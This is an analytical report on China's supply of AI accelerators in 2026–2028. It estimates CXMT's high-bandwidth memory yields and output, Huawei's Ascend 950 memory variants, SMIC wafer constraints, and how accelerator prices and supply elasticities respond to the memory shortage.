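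Reuters' sources put SK Hynix's yield at around 70% and CXMT's at 20% to 30%, but don't make clear whether these figures refer to dies or finished stacks. If they refer to stacks, CXMT's range is consistent with the 24.5% that Wang and colleagues assume for HBM3. If they refer to dies and another 30% of the stacks then fail, CXMT's overall yield is only 14% to 21%. Either way, CXMT's yield is below what some experts hoped for. They told Zakaria in 2025 that its HBM3 yield probably wouldn't pass 40% until the second half of 2026, and CXMT has since moved on to a harder product.

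One of the sources also told Reuters that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. This might be because CXMT used an older DRAM process, since Zakaria considered the process it was using in 2025 good enough only for memory up to HBM3. CXMT has sent customers two versions, a standard design and one with changes to improve the yield.

Reuters did not name the customers. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei, Cambricon and a few start-ups to use CXMT's HBM, but think Chinese designers would still prefer foreign HBM3 if they could get it. Huawei has reportedly tried to have customers find Korean memory for the Ascend 960DT, which is consistent with that preference.

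### From wafers to accelerators in 2026

Epoch AI estimated what CXMT could produce if it used its expected capacity, and the table reconstructs that estimate from public numbers. The timing, Huawei's share, XMC's output and the packaging yield are Epoch AI's assumptions, while the die and stack yields come from Wang and colleagues. A 24-gigabyte stack needs eight 3-gigabyte dies, each of which would measure 150 mm² at the density of SK Hynix's HBM3. Two other assumptions are that capacity grows linearly within each year, starting from zero in January 2025, and that base dies are not in short supply.

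| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers started at CXMT, August 2025 to July 2026 | 5,000 wspm at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026; five-month lag | 106,000 |
| Dies on those wafers | 417 per wafer | 44 million |
| Working dies | 35% | 15.4 million |
| Stacks assembled | 8 dies each | 1.93 million |
| Working stacks | 70% | 1.35 million |
| CXMT stacks for Huawei | 75% | 1.01 million |
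| XMC stacks for Huawei | A tenth of CXMT's output | 0.14 million |
| 950DTs assembled | 4 stacks each | 287,000 |
| Working 950DTs | 80% | 230,000 |

The result is within 5% of Epoch AI's 240,000. Only about one in five of the DRAM dies ends up in a working accelerator.

A full year at 30,000 wspm would be enough for 780,000 accelerators. But if CXMT's ramp is six months behind this schedule, only 36,000 wafers will start early enough to be used in 2026, enough for about 80,000 Huawei accelerators. Given the reports from October and November, 80,000 seems more realistic than 240,000. The same delay would cut the 2027 total by about two-fifths.

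Yield matters about as much as timing. At SK Hynix's 70%, the 106,000 wafers would supply about 660,000 accelerators.

Memory is also harder to scale up than logic dies because each wafer supplies fewer accelerators. After all the losses, a wafer of HBM supplies enough memory for 2.6 accelerators. A wafer of Ascend 950 logic dies supplies enough for about 20, at the 35% yield in the earlier example for SMIC. Each logic wafer therefore needs about eight HBM wafers.

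Patel and colleagues forecast 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs with Chinese HBM, based on about 2 million stacks from CXMT in 2026. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 if no package fails, or 200,000 if a fifth fail. Making 300,000 would take at least 2.4 million stacks.

Their forecast of 2 million stacks and the table's 1.35 million both come to about 32 million gigabytes, because a 910C's stacks hold 16 gigabytes each and the table's hold 24. Both forecasts rely on SemiAnalysis's figures, so they are not independent.

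### Output to 2028

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to assign 55,000 wafer starts per month to HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. They estimate this would raise CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. The next table applies the same method to each year. Its last three columns count only CXMT wafers started early enough to be in an accelerator by December. The stacks are eight-high and hold 24 gigabytes each.

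| Year | DRAM capacity at year end (wspm) | Part for HBM (wspm) | HBM wafers for the year's accelerators | Working stacks at 24.5% yield | Working stacks at 50% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 106,000 | 1.4 million | 2.8 million |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 385,000 | 4.9 million | 10 million |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 726,000 | 9.3 million | 19 million |

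The 13 million foreign stacks that Chinese companies bought before the ban held 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million gigabytes in total. If yields don't improve, CXMT won't match that amount in a single year until 2028. At a yield of 50%, CXMT would exceed that amount in 2027.

Huawei also won't get all of this memory. Epoch AI lowers its estimate of Huawei's share of CXMT's output to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, because Cambricon, Alibaba and others need HBM too.

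The wafer figures are SemiAnalysis's forecasts, and they assume that the government will push CXMT towards HBM. Earlier forecasts were too optimistic. In August 2025, Patel, Xie and Bennett expected CXMT's TSV capacity to match Micron's by the end of that year. But in September 2025 CXMT still had no tools for converting its lines, and Wang and colleagues now estimate that its HBM capacity was 2% of the total at the end of 2025.

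Even 30,000 wspm by the end of 2026 is doubtful. At the yields above, that would produce 380,000 working stacks a month, enough for about 77,000 950DTs, and it would be odd to call that "limited production". CXMT may have installed tools that it isn't fully using yet, or it may be behind schedule. In May, the Borecraft blog post *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) put the planned shift to HBM3 at about 60,000 wafers, twice SemiAnalysis's figure, but later reports make that even less likely.

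### Why DRAM lines don't convert quickly

CXMT has far more DRAM capacity than it needs for HBM, but it can't use that capacity without additional equipment. Even at the low yields above, a third of its 350,000 wspm would produce about 18 million stacks a year. To convert ordinary DRAM lines, CXMT has to add etching, deposition and plating machines for the through-silicon vias (TSVs), grinders and temporary bonders for thinning the wafers, and more machines for the solder bumps. Patel, Xie and Bennett call the TSV equipment the main bottleneck in conversion, which is why the industry now measures HBM capacity by how many wafers a company can put through the TSV step.

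Zakaria is less worried about etchers, because Chinese toolmakers already sell ones that meet the requirements on paper. He thinks learning to run the whole process well is a bigger problem. CXMT, for example, has struggled with a newer type of transistor gate that makes DRAM faster and helps it leak less current. Processor makers have used such gates for years, but their recipe can't be applied unchanged to DRAM, because a DRAM wafer also carries memory cells that tolerate less heat.

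New memory lines typically take nine to twelve months to reach meaningful yields, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. Suppose CXMT finishes installing HBM tools on a line in January 2027. If HBM follows the same pattern, the line would reach meaningful yields between October 2027 and January 2028. Adding Epoch AI's five-month lag, the first large batch of accelerators would follow between March and June 2028. Wafers made before yields improve would supply some memory earlier, but at a high cost per stack.

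### What the DRAM shortage does to CXMT's incentives

The worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM extremely profitable. CXMT earned 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, after losing 2.3 billion a year earlier (Yicai, *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit*, 2026). In the third quarter, its revenue was seven times that of a year earlier and its gross margin reached 89.5% (박, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, 2026). Most of the growth came from higher prices. In the first quarter, for example, CXMT shipped 11% more memory than in the previous quarter, while its average price rose by 57%.

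CXMT can't use the same wafer for both HBM and ordinary DRAM. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer yields more than three times as much memory when it is used for ordinary DRAM. The market research firm Counterpoint, which 박 cites, put the average DRAM price in the third quarter at $1.90 a gigabit, or about $15 a gigabyte. CXMT would therefore need to sell HBM for at least $46 a gigabyte to earn the same revenue per wafer, and it would still have to pay for the stacking.

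At CXMT's current yields, the break-even price of HBM is higher still, at about $97 a gigabyte. With the dies and yields in the worked example, a wafer supplies about 310 gigabytes of working HBM. It would supply about 1,950 gigabytes of ordinary memory, more than six times as much, at the density of SK Hynix's ordinary DRAM and with 80% of the dies working. At the break-even price, the memory for one 96-gigabyte 950DT would cost more than $9,000, nearly half of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the whole accelerator. These figures are rough because Counterpoint's average includes some HBM and CXMT's prices are slightly below those of its rivals.

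Chinese accelerator makers may be willing to pay that much. They already pay grey-market prices for HBM, and one of Reuters' sources expects CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign memory. But CXMT has little commercial reason to hurry. It has signed long-term supply agreements with several major customers, according to Zhang. CXMT also did not mention HBM when it set out in its share prospectus how it would spend 29.5 billion yuan on production lines and DRAM research.

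The government has more reason to want HBM, and it has influence over CXMT. State investors hold well over 30% of the company, and Hefei's city government funded it through almost a decade of losses. Alibaba, which owns nearly 4%, has mixed interests, because its cloud business buys CXMT's ordinary memory while its chip designers need HBM.

HBM would be more attractive to CXMT if DRAM prices fell, but Wang and colleagues expect the DRAM shortage to worsen in 2027 and possibly last through 2028. Until it eases, CXMT will probably switch to HBM faster only if the state pressures it to or accelerator makers pay far more for HBM than it costs elsewhere.

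## Can Huawei design chips around the memory shortage?

Huawei can partly design around the memory shortage. About half of its 2026 accelerators use slower memory that Chinese factories already make in bulk, which roughly doubles the number of units. Useful computing power rises less, by between 45% and 78%, because slower memory limits performance in much of the work. Huawei could also put more logic in each package for the same amount of HBM, but that would use up SMIC's wafers faster.

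### One logic die, two products

The Ascend 950PR and 950DT differ only in their memory. They have the same logic dies, so their peak speed is the same. Epoch AI gives these specifications, and the last column is calculated from them.

| | Capacity | Bandwidth | Bandwidth per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 25 GB/s |
| 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 12.5 GB/s |
| 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 28 GB/s |
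| 950DT, smaller version | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 42 GB/s |

The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but can read it only half as fast.

The smaller 950DT, which has 96 GB and runs at full speed, is a way to save memory. It probably has four shorter stacks, each with eight DRAM dies instead of the twelve in the 144 GB version, because a 144 GB chip with one broken stack would have 108 GB and only 3 TB/s. A stack's bandwidth depends on its interface and not on its height, so the memory dies in two large 950DTs are enough for three small ones with the same bandwidth.

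### What are HiBL and HiZQ?

Huawei announced two memories of its own design in September 2025, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) describes HiBL as the cheaper of the two, intended for reading prompts and for recommendation systems, and HiZQ as intended for training models and generating answers. Huawei described HiBL as more cost-effective than HBM3E and HBM4E, according to *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (すまほん!!, 2026).

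Huawei calls both memories HBM, and so does most news coverage, including Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025). Epoch AI thinks HiBL is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. The 950PR went into mass production in early 2026, when CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR and hardly any HBM. In a photograph said to show the chip, the memory modules are also too far from the logic dies for HBM, though nobody has confirmed that the photograph is genuine.

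The specifications also fit Epoch AI's explanation, because a new HBM with half the bandwidth of the 910C's old HBM2E would be a strange design. LPDDR could reach 1.6 TB/s with about 1,500 data lines at 8.5 gigabits a second each, whereas the eight stacks in a 910C have more than 8,000 lines. Epoch AI also thinks CXMT might have made a custom memory for Huawei that follows no industry standard.

CXMT is the most likely supplier of the dies for HiBL, and the order would be small for it. If a fifth of packages fail, making 750,000 of the 950PR would take 120 million gigabytes of memory. At the 1,950 gigabytes per wafer estimated earlier for ordinary DRAM, that is about 5,000 wafers a month, less than 2% of CXMT's capacity. At $15 a gigabyte, the memory for one 950PR costs about $1,900, while CXMT would have to charge more than $9,000 to break even on the HBM in a small 950DT. Huawei can probably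 buy as much LPDDR as it wants at the market price, which it can't do with HBM.

HiZQ is harder to source. CXMT has sent Huawei samples of HBM3, according to a DIGITIMES report relayed by Wccftech, and XMC makes some HBM for Huawei. But the 950DT needs 1 TB/s from each of its four stacks to reach its advertised 4 TB/s, and the HBM3 standard allows at most 819 GB/s per stack. CXMT's HBM3E reportedly performs more like HBM3. Four stacks at the HBM3 limit would supply 3.3 TB/s, so 950DTs with Chinese memory may fall short unless Huawei has given HiZQ a wider interface.

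### Why slow memory hurts less in prefill

A language model answers a question in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In both stages, the chip has to fetch the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, from memory. During prefill, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for thousands of tokens, but during decode it has to fetch the weights again for every new token.

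For example, a model with 50 billion one-byte weights needs about 100 billion operations per token. Either version of the 950 can do these in 0.1 milliseconds at its peak 8-bit speed.

| | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching all the weights once | 31 ms | 12.5 ms |
| Calculations for a 4,000-token prompt | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| Calculations for one new token | 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms |

Each chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time, so the slower operation determines the time taken. Both chips take 400 ms to process the prompt, so the 950PR's lower memory bandwidth doesn't slow it down. In decode, the 950PR takes 31 ms per token and the 950DT takes 12.5 ms, and the arithmetic units on both chips are idle more than 99% of the time.

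Data centres reduce this waste by generating answers for many users at once, so each read of the weights serves all of them. This helps only up to a point, because each conversation also has its own stored data (the KV cache), which the chip must reread for each token.

Splitting the two stages between different chips therefore makes sense even for a company that can choose its memory. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which uses graphics memory instead of HBM, has nearly the same specifications as the 950PR. Unlike Huawei, Nvidia can also supply millions of HBM accelerators for the decode stage.

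### The custom HBM at ISSCC

Huawei will present another memory design in February 2027 at ISSCC, a major chip design conference in San Francisco. IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026) gives the details from the draft programme. The paper's title describes a custom five-layer HBM with 64 channels, 4,096 data lines and built-in memory controllers. The HBM4 standard has half as many channels and data lines.

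Extra lines can make up for slow DRAM. At the same conference, Samsung will present an HBM4E stack that runs at 17 gigabits a second per line, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). If Samsung's stack has the 2,048 lines of HBM4, Huawei's could match its bandwidth at 8.5 gigabits a second per line. That would suit Huawei, whose Chinese suppliers are behind on speed.

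The difficulty is how Huawei joins the layers. Hybrid bonding presses copper pads directly together without solder, which leaves room for many more connections. In the wafer-on-wafer version, the factory bonds whole wafers and then cuts them into stacks. Makers of ordinary HBM test the dies before stacking and leave out the bad ones, but that isn't possible here. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, 59% of five-layer stacks have no bad die. That falls to 33% if 80% of the dies work, and to 0.5% at the 35% yield that Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT's HBM3 dies. Spare circuits can make some stacks with bad dies usable, but bonding will also ruin some stacks.

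No memory company uses hybrid bonding to make HBM in volume yet. SK Hynix expects the technique to reach large-scale use with HBM4E or HBM5, according to 王. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) explains that the industry standards body relaxed the height limit for HBM packages, which let manufacturers keep using solder bumps longer.

The programme gives no capacity, speed or yield for Huawei's design and does not name a manufacturer. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) notes that the Bloomberg report it summarises did not establish how close the design is to commercial production. It is also unclear whether the design is related to the memory planned for Ascend chips.

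There are some reasons to take it seriously. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory, most of the bonding tools are outside US export controls, and CXMT will present its own research on wafer bonding at ISSCC. Still, this memory is unlikely to be in large numbers of accelerators before 2028. Even then, someone would have to make the DRAM wafers and put through-silicon vias in them, and CXMT doesn't have enough equipment for that today.

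### More computing power per gigabyte

Huawei could also use its HBM more sparingly by attaching more logic to each gigabyte, as Nvidia already does. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte as the 950DT, and that the ratio will rise to about 9 in 2028. The table converts these ratios into H100-equivalents per terabyte of memory.

| | H100e per terabyte |
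|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 5.9 |
| Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | 5.3 |
| Ascend 950DT, 144 GB | 3.5 |
| Ascend 960 | 3.5 |
| Nvidia's 2026 chips | 14 |
| Nvidia's 2028 chips | 32 |

Huawei plans to put more memory in its chips despite the shortage. The Ascend 960 doubles both the computing power and the memory of the 950, so it provides no more computing power per gigabyte than the large 950DT, and a third less than the small one. すまほん!! reports that Huawei has brought the 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027, and the chip will reportedly depend largely on Korean memory. Nvidia, under the same pressure, is considering versions of its Rubin Ultra with as little as 192 GB of memory, down from the 1 TB originally reported.

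A design that uses less memory per logic die would require more dies from SMIC. If CXMT ran 30,000 HBM wafers a month for a full year, Huawei would have enough memory for about 780,000 small 950DTs. The next table keeps that memory supply fixed and adds logic dies of the 950's size. It assumes, as before, that 35% of the dies work and a fifth of packages fail.

| Logic dies per 96 GB | H100e per year | SMIC wafers per month |
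|---|---|---|
| 2 (the 950DT) | 390,000 | 3,300 |
| 4 | 790,000 | 6,500 |
| 5.4 (Nvidia's ratio in 2026) | 1.1 million | 8,800 |
| 12 (Nvidia's ratio in 2028) | 2.4 million | 20,000 |

The last row would use all of China's advanced wafers if Nikkei Asia's figure of under 20,000 is right. Nvidia can reach such ratios with far less silicon because TSMC fits twice as many transistors into the same area. Packages with more dies would also fail more often than the table assumes.

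Doubling the logic looks feasible, since 6,500 wafers a month is within most estimates of what SMIC could give Huawei. But it would do little for decode, because the number of HBM stacks and the total bandwidth would stay the same. The extra logic would mainly speed up prefill and training, and the 950PR already handles prefill without HBM. That may be why Huawei has shown little interest in chips with less HBM relative to their logic, though training would still benefit from them.

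### How much the 950PR adds

The next table compares Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 with and without the 950PR. It also measures bandwidth in H100 equivalents, at 3.35 TB/s each, and assumes that Huawei couldn't have found HBM for the extra 750,000 chips.

| | Units | Computing power (H100e) | Bandwidth (in H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C and 950DT | 750,000 | 490,000 | 790,000 |
| 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
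| Increase from the 950PR | 100% | 78% | 45% |

The last two percentages are limits on how much more work the whole fleet can do when it runs language models. If decode took up all the time, only bandwidth would matter and the gain would be 45%. If prefill took up nearly half the time or more, the gain would be the full 78%. If prefill took up a fifth of the time, the fleet could answer about 58% more requests, with the 950PRs doing all the prefill and some of the decode. Real systems would gain somewhat less because they have to move data between the two kinds of chip.

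The gains are larger if CXMT is late. If there is only enough Chinese HBM for 80,000 950DTs, as now seems likely, the 950PR adds 127% to units, 93% to computing power and 59% to bandwidth.

Huawei could repeat the substitution in later chips, but Epoch AI finds no sign of it in the company's memory plans through 2029. Models that need less bandwidth would make slower memory more useful. DeepSeek is helping Huawei design future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*, so the two companies could in principle adapt models and hardware to each other. Nvidia's customers would also benefit from models that need less bandwidth.

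The 950PR is a good use of logic dies only while Huawei has more of them than it can pair with HBM. It uses the same two dies as a 950DT but can generate text at only 40% of the speed. Once HBM is plentiful enough that SMIC's wafers become the bottleneck, each 950PR will use dies that would be more useful in a 950DT.

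## What limits output now, and does a higher price raise it?

Memory limits Huawei's output now. It probably also limits its Chinese rivals' output of their most advanced accelerators, although these companies are short of wafers too. Because nobody can make much more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at short notice, a higher price adds almost nothing to output within a few months. Over one to two years, a 10% higher price might raise output of accelerators with HBM by 2% to 10%.

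### Memory or wafers?

Epoch AI thinks HBM is the bottleneck, and so do Patel and colleagues, who point out that in trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. That fits a memory shortage, but Beijing may have asked for HBM because it seemed the easier concession to get.

The case that wafers limit output comes from DIGITIMES, where Liang and Li described 15 chipmakers competing for SMIC's 7 nm capacity in July 2026. They compared that capacity with design skill, not memory, so memory could still be the tighter limit.

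*华为43%，寒武11%*, a pseudonymous column published the same month on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, gives a more detailed version. It puts demand for Chinese AI chips in 2026 at 4.2 million and SMIC's maximum supply at 2.6 million. It also divides SMIC's N+2 wafers among chip designers. In the table, the wafer numbers for T-Head and the other designers are calculated from their shares.

| Designer | Share of N+2 wafers | Wafers per month |
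|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 43% | 15,000 |
| Cambricon | 9–11% | 3,000–4,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 5–8% | 1,800–2,800 |
| All others | 38–43% | 13,000–15,000 |

These shares imply a total of 35,000 wafers a month, but the columnist gives SMIC's target for the end of 2026 as 70,000. The lower total fits the supply figure better, since 2.6 million chips would then be about six per wafer, close to the seven 910Cs in the earlier example. The columnist also assigns Cambricon another 30,000 wafers a month on a different process, which can't be right, because that would be 360,000 wafers a year for a company that will probably ship about 220,000 accelerators. The allocation is a rough guide at best, although Nikkei Asia's sources also rank Huawei first, followed by Cambricon and T-Head.

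SMIC considers more than price when deciding which customers to supply. On its August earnings call, transcribed in Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans): Price hikes lift GPM, depreciation still a drag* (2026), managers said they would honour long-term commitments and not drop those customers for newcomers who pay more. The 钛媒体 columnist writes that Huawei has a five-year contract, and that the order in which SMIC serves other customers depends on national priorities, state shareholders and the local governments that co-own its factories.

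More companies are seeking chip manufacturing capacity. In *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips*, columnist Li (2026) reports that Chinese AI model developers are designing their own chips, and that Baidu's Kunlunxin, which mainly used Samsung's factories, is moving production to SMIC.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 will probably send many more orders to Chinese chip factories. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报, reports that the rule ended an exemption for chip designers with headquarters in China. The exemption had let foreign factories make chips of 16 nm and below for them if the factory or an approved packaging firm certified that each chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. These designers now need an official classification in advance or a licence, and some makers of phone, car and networking chips are considering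 Chinese factories as a backup.

Lin Meibing, chief analyst at ICTIME, told the newspaper that HBM is the worst bottleneck and advanced wafers are second. Lin said that chip designers had already claimed nearly all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and that substantial new capacity would ramp up only in the second half. But foreign memory makers have sold almost all the HBM3E they can make in 2027, mostly to Nvidia and foreign cloud companies.

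### What each designer is short of

If a product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, a company that makes only that product is short of one input at a time. An industry can still be short of two inputs if different companies lack different ones. A natural way to reconcile the two views is to suppose that Huawei, which is first in line for wafers, lacks only memory, while its rivals as a group lack both.

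Huawei's behaviour is consistent with having logic dies to spare but not enough HBM. It puts two logic dies into each 950PR, even though the same dies could generate text much faster in a 950DT. It has also reportedly asked customers to find their own HBM. This is weaker evidence, because HBM is a standard part that customers can buy from brokers, while only Huawei's suppliers can make Ascend dies.

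Huawei may not have a large surplus of wafers. Its phones and accelerators need 15,000 to 21,000 wafers a month by the earlier estimate, so an allocation of 15,000 would leave none over. The column covers only N+2, so Huawei may also get N+3 wafers. It can also move wafers from phones to accelerators, but it has no other product to take HBM from.

Cambricon is the best test of what limits Huawei's rivals, and HBM appears to limit its output more than logic dies do. Its new chip, the Siyuan 690, has two logic dies and 196 GB of HBM3, according to a brokerage report cited in 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. If Huawei takes 75% of CXMT's HBM, the earlier estimate for 2026 leaves about 340,000 stacks, or 8 million gigabytes, for everyone else. Even if Cambricon gets all of it, that is enough for 33,000 of these chips after packaging losses. At 3,500 wafers a month, there would be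 enough logic dies for about 270,000 chips a year, assuming the dies are as large as the 910C's and 20% of them work.

Cambricon would therefore run out of Chinese memory long before it ran out of wafers, so it must depend heavily on foreign HBM for chips like this. Some of the inventory it has built up this year may be dies that still lack memory. Even with unlimited memory, its wafer supply would keep output well below its target of 500,000 accelerators, unless many were one-die models. The rivals have too little of both inputs to meet their plans, but the memory shortage seems to limit output of their best products before the wafer shortage does.

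Wafer supply matters more for accelerators that use the memory found in phones or graphics cards instead of HBM. Their designers don't have to compete for HBM, but they still have to wait for manufacturing capacity at SMIC.

The backlog of orders probably overstates the wafer shortage. SMIC's managers said in August that some customers for phone and consumer chips were stockpiling because they feared shortages and higher prices. AI chip designers have the same reason to order more than they need.

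### How the scarcest input sets the elasticity

Suppose that a product uses inputs in fixed proportions and that competition keeps its price equal to its cost. To make 1% more, the industry needs 1% more of every input. If the supply elasticity of an input is *e*, its price has to rise by 1/*e* per cent to attract that extra supply. If the input makes up a share *s* of the product's cost, it then adds *s*/*e* per cent to the total cost. Adding this up over all inputs gives the price rise needed for 1% more output, which is 1/*E*:

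1/*E* = *s*₁/*e*₁ + *s*₂/*e*₂ + *s*₃/*e*₃ + …

This example uses invented numbers. The last column shows how far each input's price rises when the price of the accelerator rises by 10%.

| Input | Share of cost | Elasticity | Share ÷ elasticity | Rise in input price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 40% | 0.2 | 2.00 | 23% |
| Logic dies | 25% | 2 | 0.125 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 35% | 5 | 0.07 | 0.9% |
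| Total | 100% | | 2.195 | |

*E* is 1 ÷ 2.195, or about 0.46, so a 10% higher price raises accelerator output by about 4.6%. HBM accounts for 91% of the total in the fourth column, so doubling its elasticity raises *E* from 0.46 to 0.84, while doubling that of logic dies raises it only to 0.47. If HBM's elasticity stays at 0.2, *E* cannot exceed 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5, even with unlimited supplies of every other input at a constant price.

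The accelerator's elasticity, *E*, is higher than HBM's because a 10% rise in the accelerator's price lets makers pay 23% more for HBM. This effect weakens as HBM gets more expensive. If the price of HBM tripled while other input prices stayed the same, HBM would make up two-thirds of the accelerator's cost, and *E* would fall to 0.29.

The real share of logic dies is probably far below 25%. Judging by the totals given earlier, the wafers Huawei got from TSMC cost at most about $14,000 each. Even if SMIC charged $20,000 per wafer, at 25 accelerators per wafer the two dies in a 950 would cost about $1,000, including those lost in failed packages. So Huawei could easily pay twice as much for wafers. Whether paying more would get it more wafers depends on how SMIC and the government allocate capacity, which the formula leaves out.

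The formula also leaves out design changes. Because Huawei can sell the 950PR, total output is more elastic than the formula would imply for a chip that must have HBM.

The elasticity of supply also depends on who else uses an input. Phone makers also use SMIC's advanced wafers, so accelerator makers can in principle outbid them for some, even when the total is fixed. If accelerators take 30% of those wafers, and other users buy 0.5% less for each 1% rise in the wafer price, the supply available to accelerator makers has an elasticity of 0.7 × 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.2. Accelerator makers can't get more finished HBM in China this way, because practically all of it already goes into accelerators.

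### Prices in 2026

Most of the price evidence comes from Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). 观察者网 gives that report's prices for Huawei's older products. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) adds the dollar price of the 950DT.

| Item | Price | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei 950DT | Above 250,000 yuan ($37,255) | 20–50% in two months |
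| Huawei 950PR | From about 60,000 to over 80,000 yuan | A third or more since the start of 2026 |
| Huawei 910C | From about 90,000 to over 110,000 yuan | 22% or more since the start of 2026 |
| Cambricon 690 | Not disclosed | 20–30% in two months |
| MetaX and Iluvatar accelerators | Not disclosed | Similar |
| Smuggled HBM3E unit | From several hundred dollars to about $4,000 | At least fourfold in a year |
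| SMIC wafers, average of all types | About $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent | About 11% in a year |

The HBM3E price comes from a Shenzhen broker quoted by Stan. The wafer price is a calculation in 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026), and it also reflects changes in which products SMIC sells.

Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, which is now far too low. Even before the latest rise, Huawei was quoting roughly 167,000 to 208,000 yuan, or $25,000 to $31,000. Using the $20,000 price, Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's B300, at $40,000, offers about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. If the 950DT sells for $37,255, the B300 offers 6.3 times as much computing power per dollar and almost twice as much bandwidth. Huawei quoted its prices before the 950DT went on sale, so buyers may pay a different amount.

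At grey-market prices, HBM would be the largest cost in a 950DT. If a "unit" is one stack, the chip's four stacks cost about $16,000 before packaging losses, or 43% of the quoted price. That is close to the hypothetical 40% in the example.

Reuters' sources attribute the price rises to the cost of HBM, but this doesn't fully explain two of them. Huawei makes the 910C largely with memory it bought before the ban, so its costs for that memory haven't risen. The higher price reflects what the memory would now cost to replace, or what buyers are willing to pay. Liang reported that the 910C had also sold out by August, so its price could rise without reducing sales.

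The 950PR's price has risen by 20,000 yuan. By the earlier estimate, all its memory costs about 13,000 yuan, so memory costs can't explain the whole increase. Strong demand probably explains much of the rest. Buyers who can't get a 950DT may settle for a 950PR, so a shortage of HBM can push up the 950PR's price even though it probably contains none.

Price increases favour memory over wafers as the bottleneck, but much less strongly than their sizes suggest. Smuggled HBM costs at least four times as much as a year ago, while SMIC's average wafer price has risen by 11%. But SMIC rations its wafers, so they can be very scarce without being expensive, and its average price covers both old and new processes. HBM has also become more expensive everywhere, not only in China. China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026) reports that memory costs have risen five- to sevenfold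 since early 2025.

### Why price rises alone don't measure elasticity

Added capacity and higher utilization account for only about 2% more output at SMIC in the second quarter of 2026, although its shipments rose by 14.4%. SMIC (2026) reported that its monthly capacity grew by 1.7% and that the share of capacity in use rose from 93.1% to 93.7%. Its average price rose by 5.7%, so dividing shipment growth by price growth gives an elasticity of 2.5, which probably overstates how much output responds to price.

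SMIC's managers explained the rest in the August call. Customers wanted wafers urgently, so SMIC sped up those that were almost finished and slowed some new work. It delivered wafers sooner but didn't make many more. The managers warned that they couldn't do much more of this in the third quarter and that capacity grows steadily, without surges.

Shipments still rose by 5.7% in the third quarter. About two-thirds of the increase came from fuller use of SMIC's machines, which ran at 97.3% of capacity, and the rest came from new capacity. According to 经济观察报, SMIC slowed engineering and research wafers to fill urgent orders. A foundry normally reserves only about 5% of its capacity for that work, so SMIC has little more it can divert to orders, and doing so can delay the improvements that raise yields. None of these figures is specific to the 7 nm lines.

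SMIC is still raising prices. It told customers to expect "fairer pricing" (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). It forecasts that fourth-quarter revenue will grow by 4% to 6%, with about half of the growth coming from volume and half from higher prices and a better product mix (付 and 王, 2026, *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*). The industry is discussing another round of price increases, according to Yicai Global's *China’s SMIC, Hua Hong Post Triple-Digit Profit Gains for Second Quarter*.

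Iluvatar's sales to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are a similar case. In June, Reuters reported that Iluvatar would deliver at least 50,000 accelerators to ByteDance in 2026. By September, the number had risen to 100,000, but Iluvatar got some of them by diverting accelerators it had planned to use itself, so China's total supply rose by less than ByteDance's.

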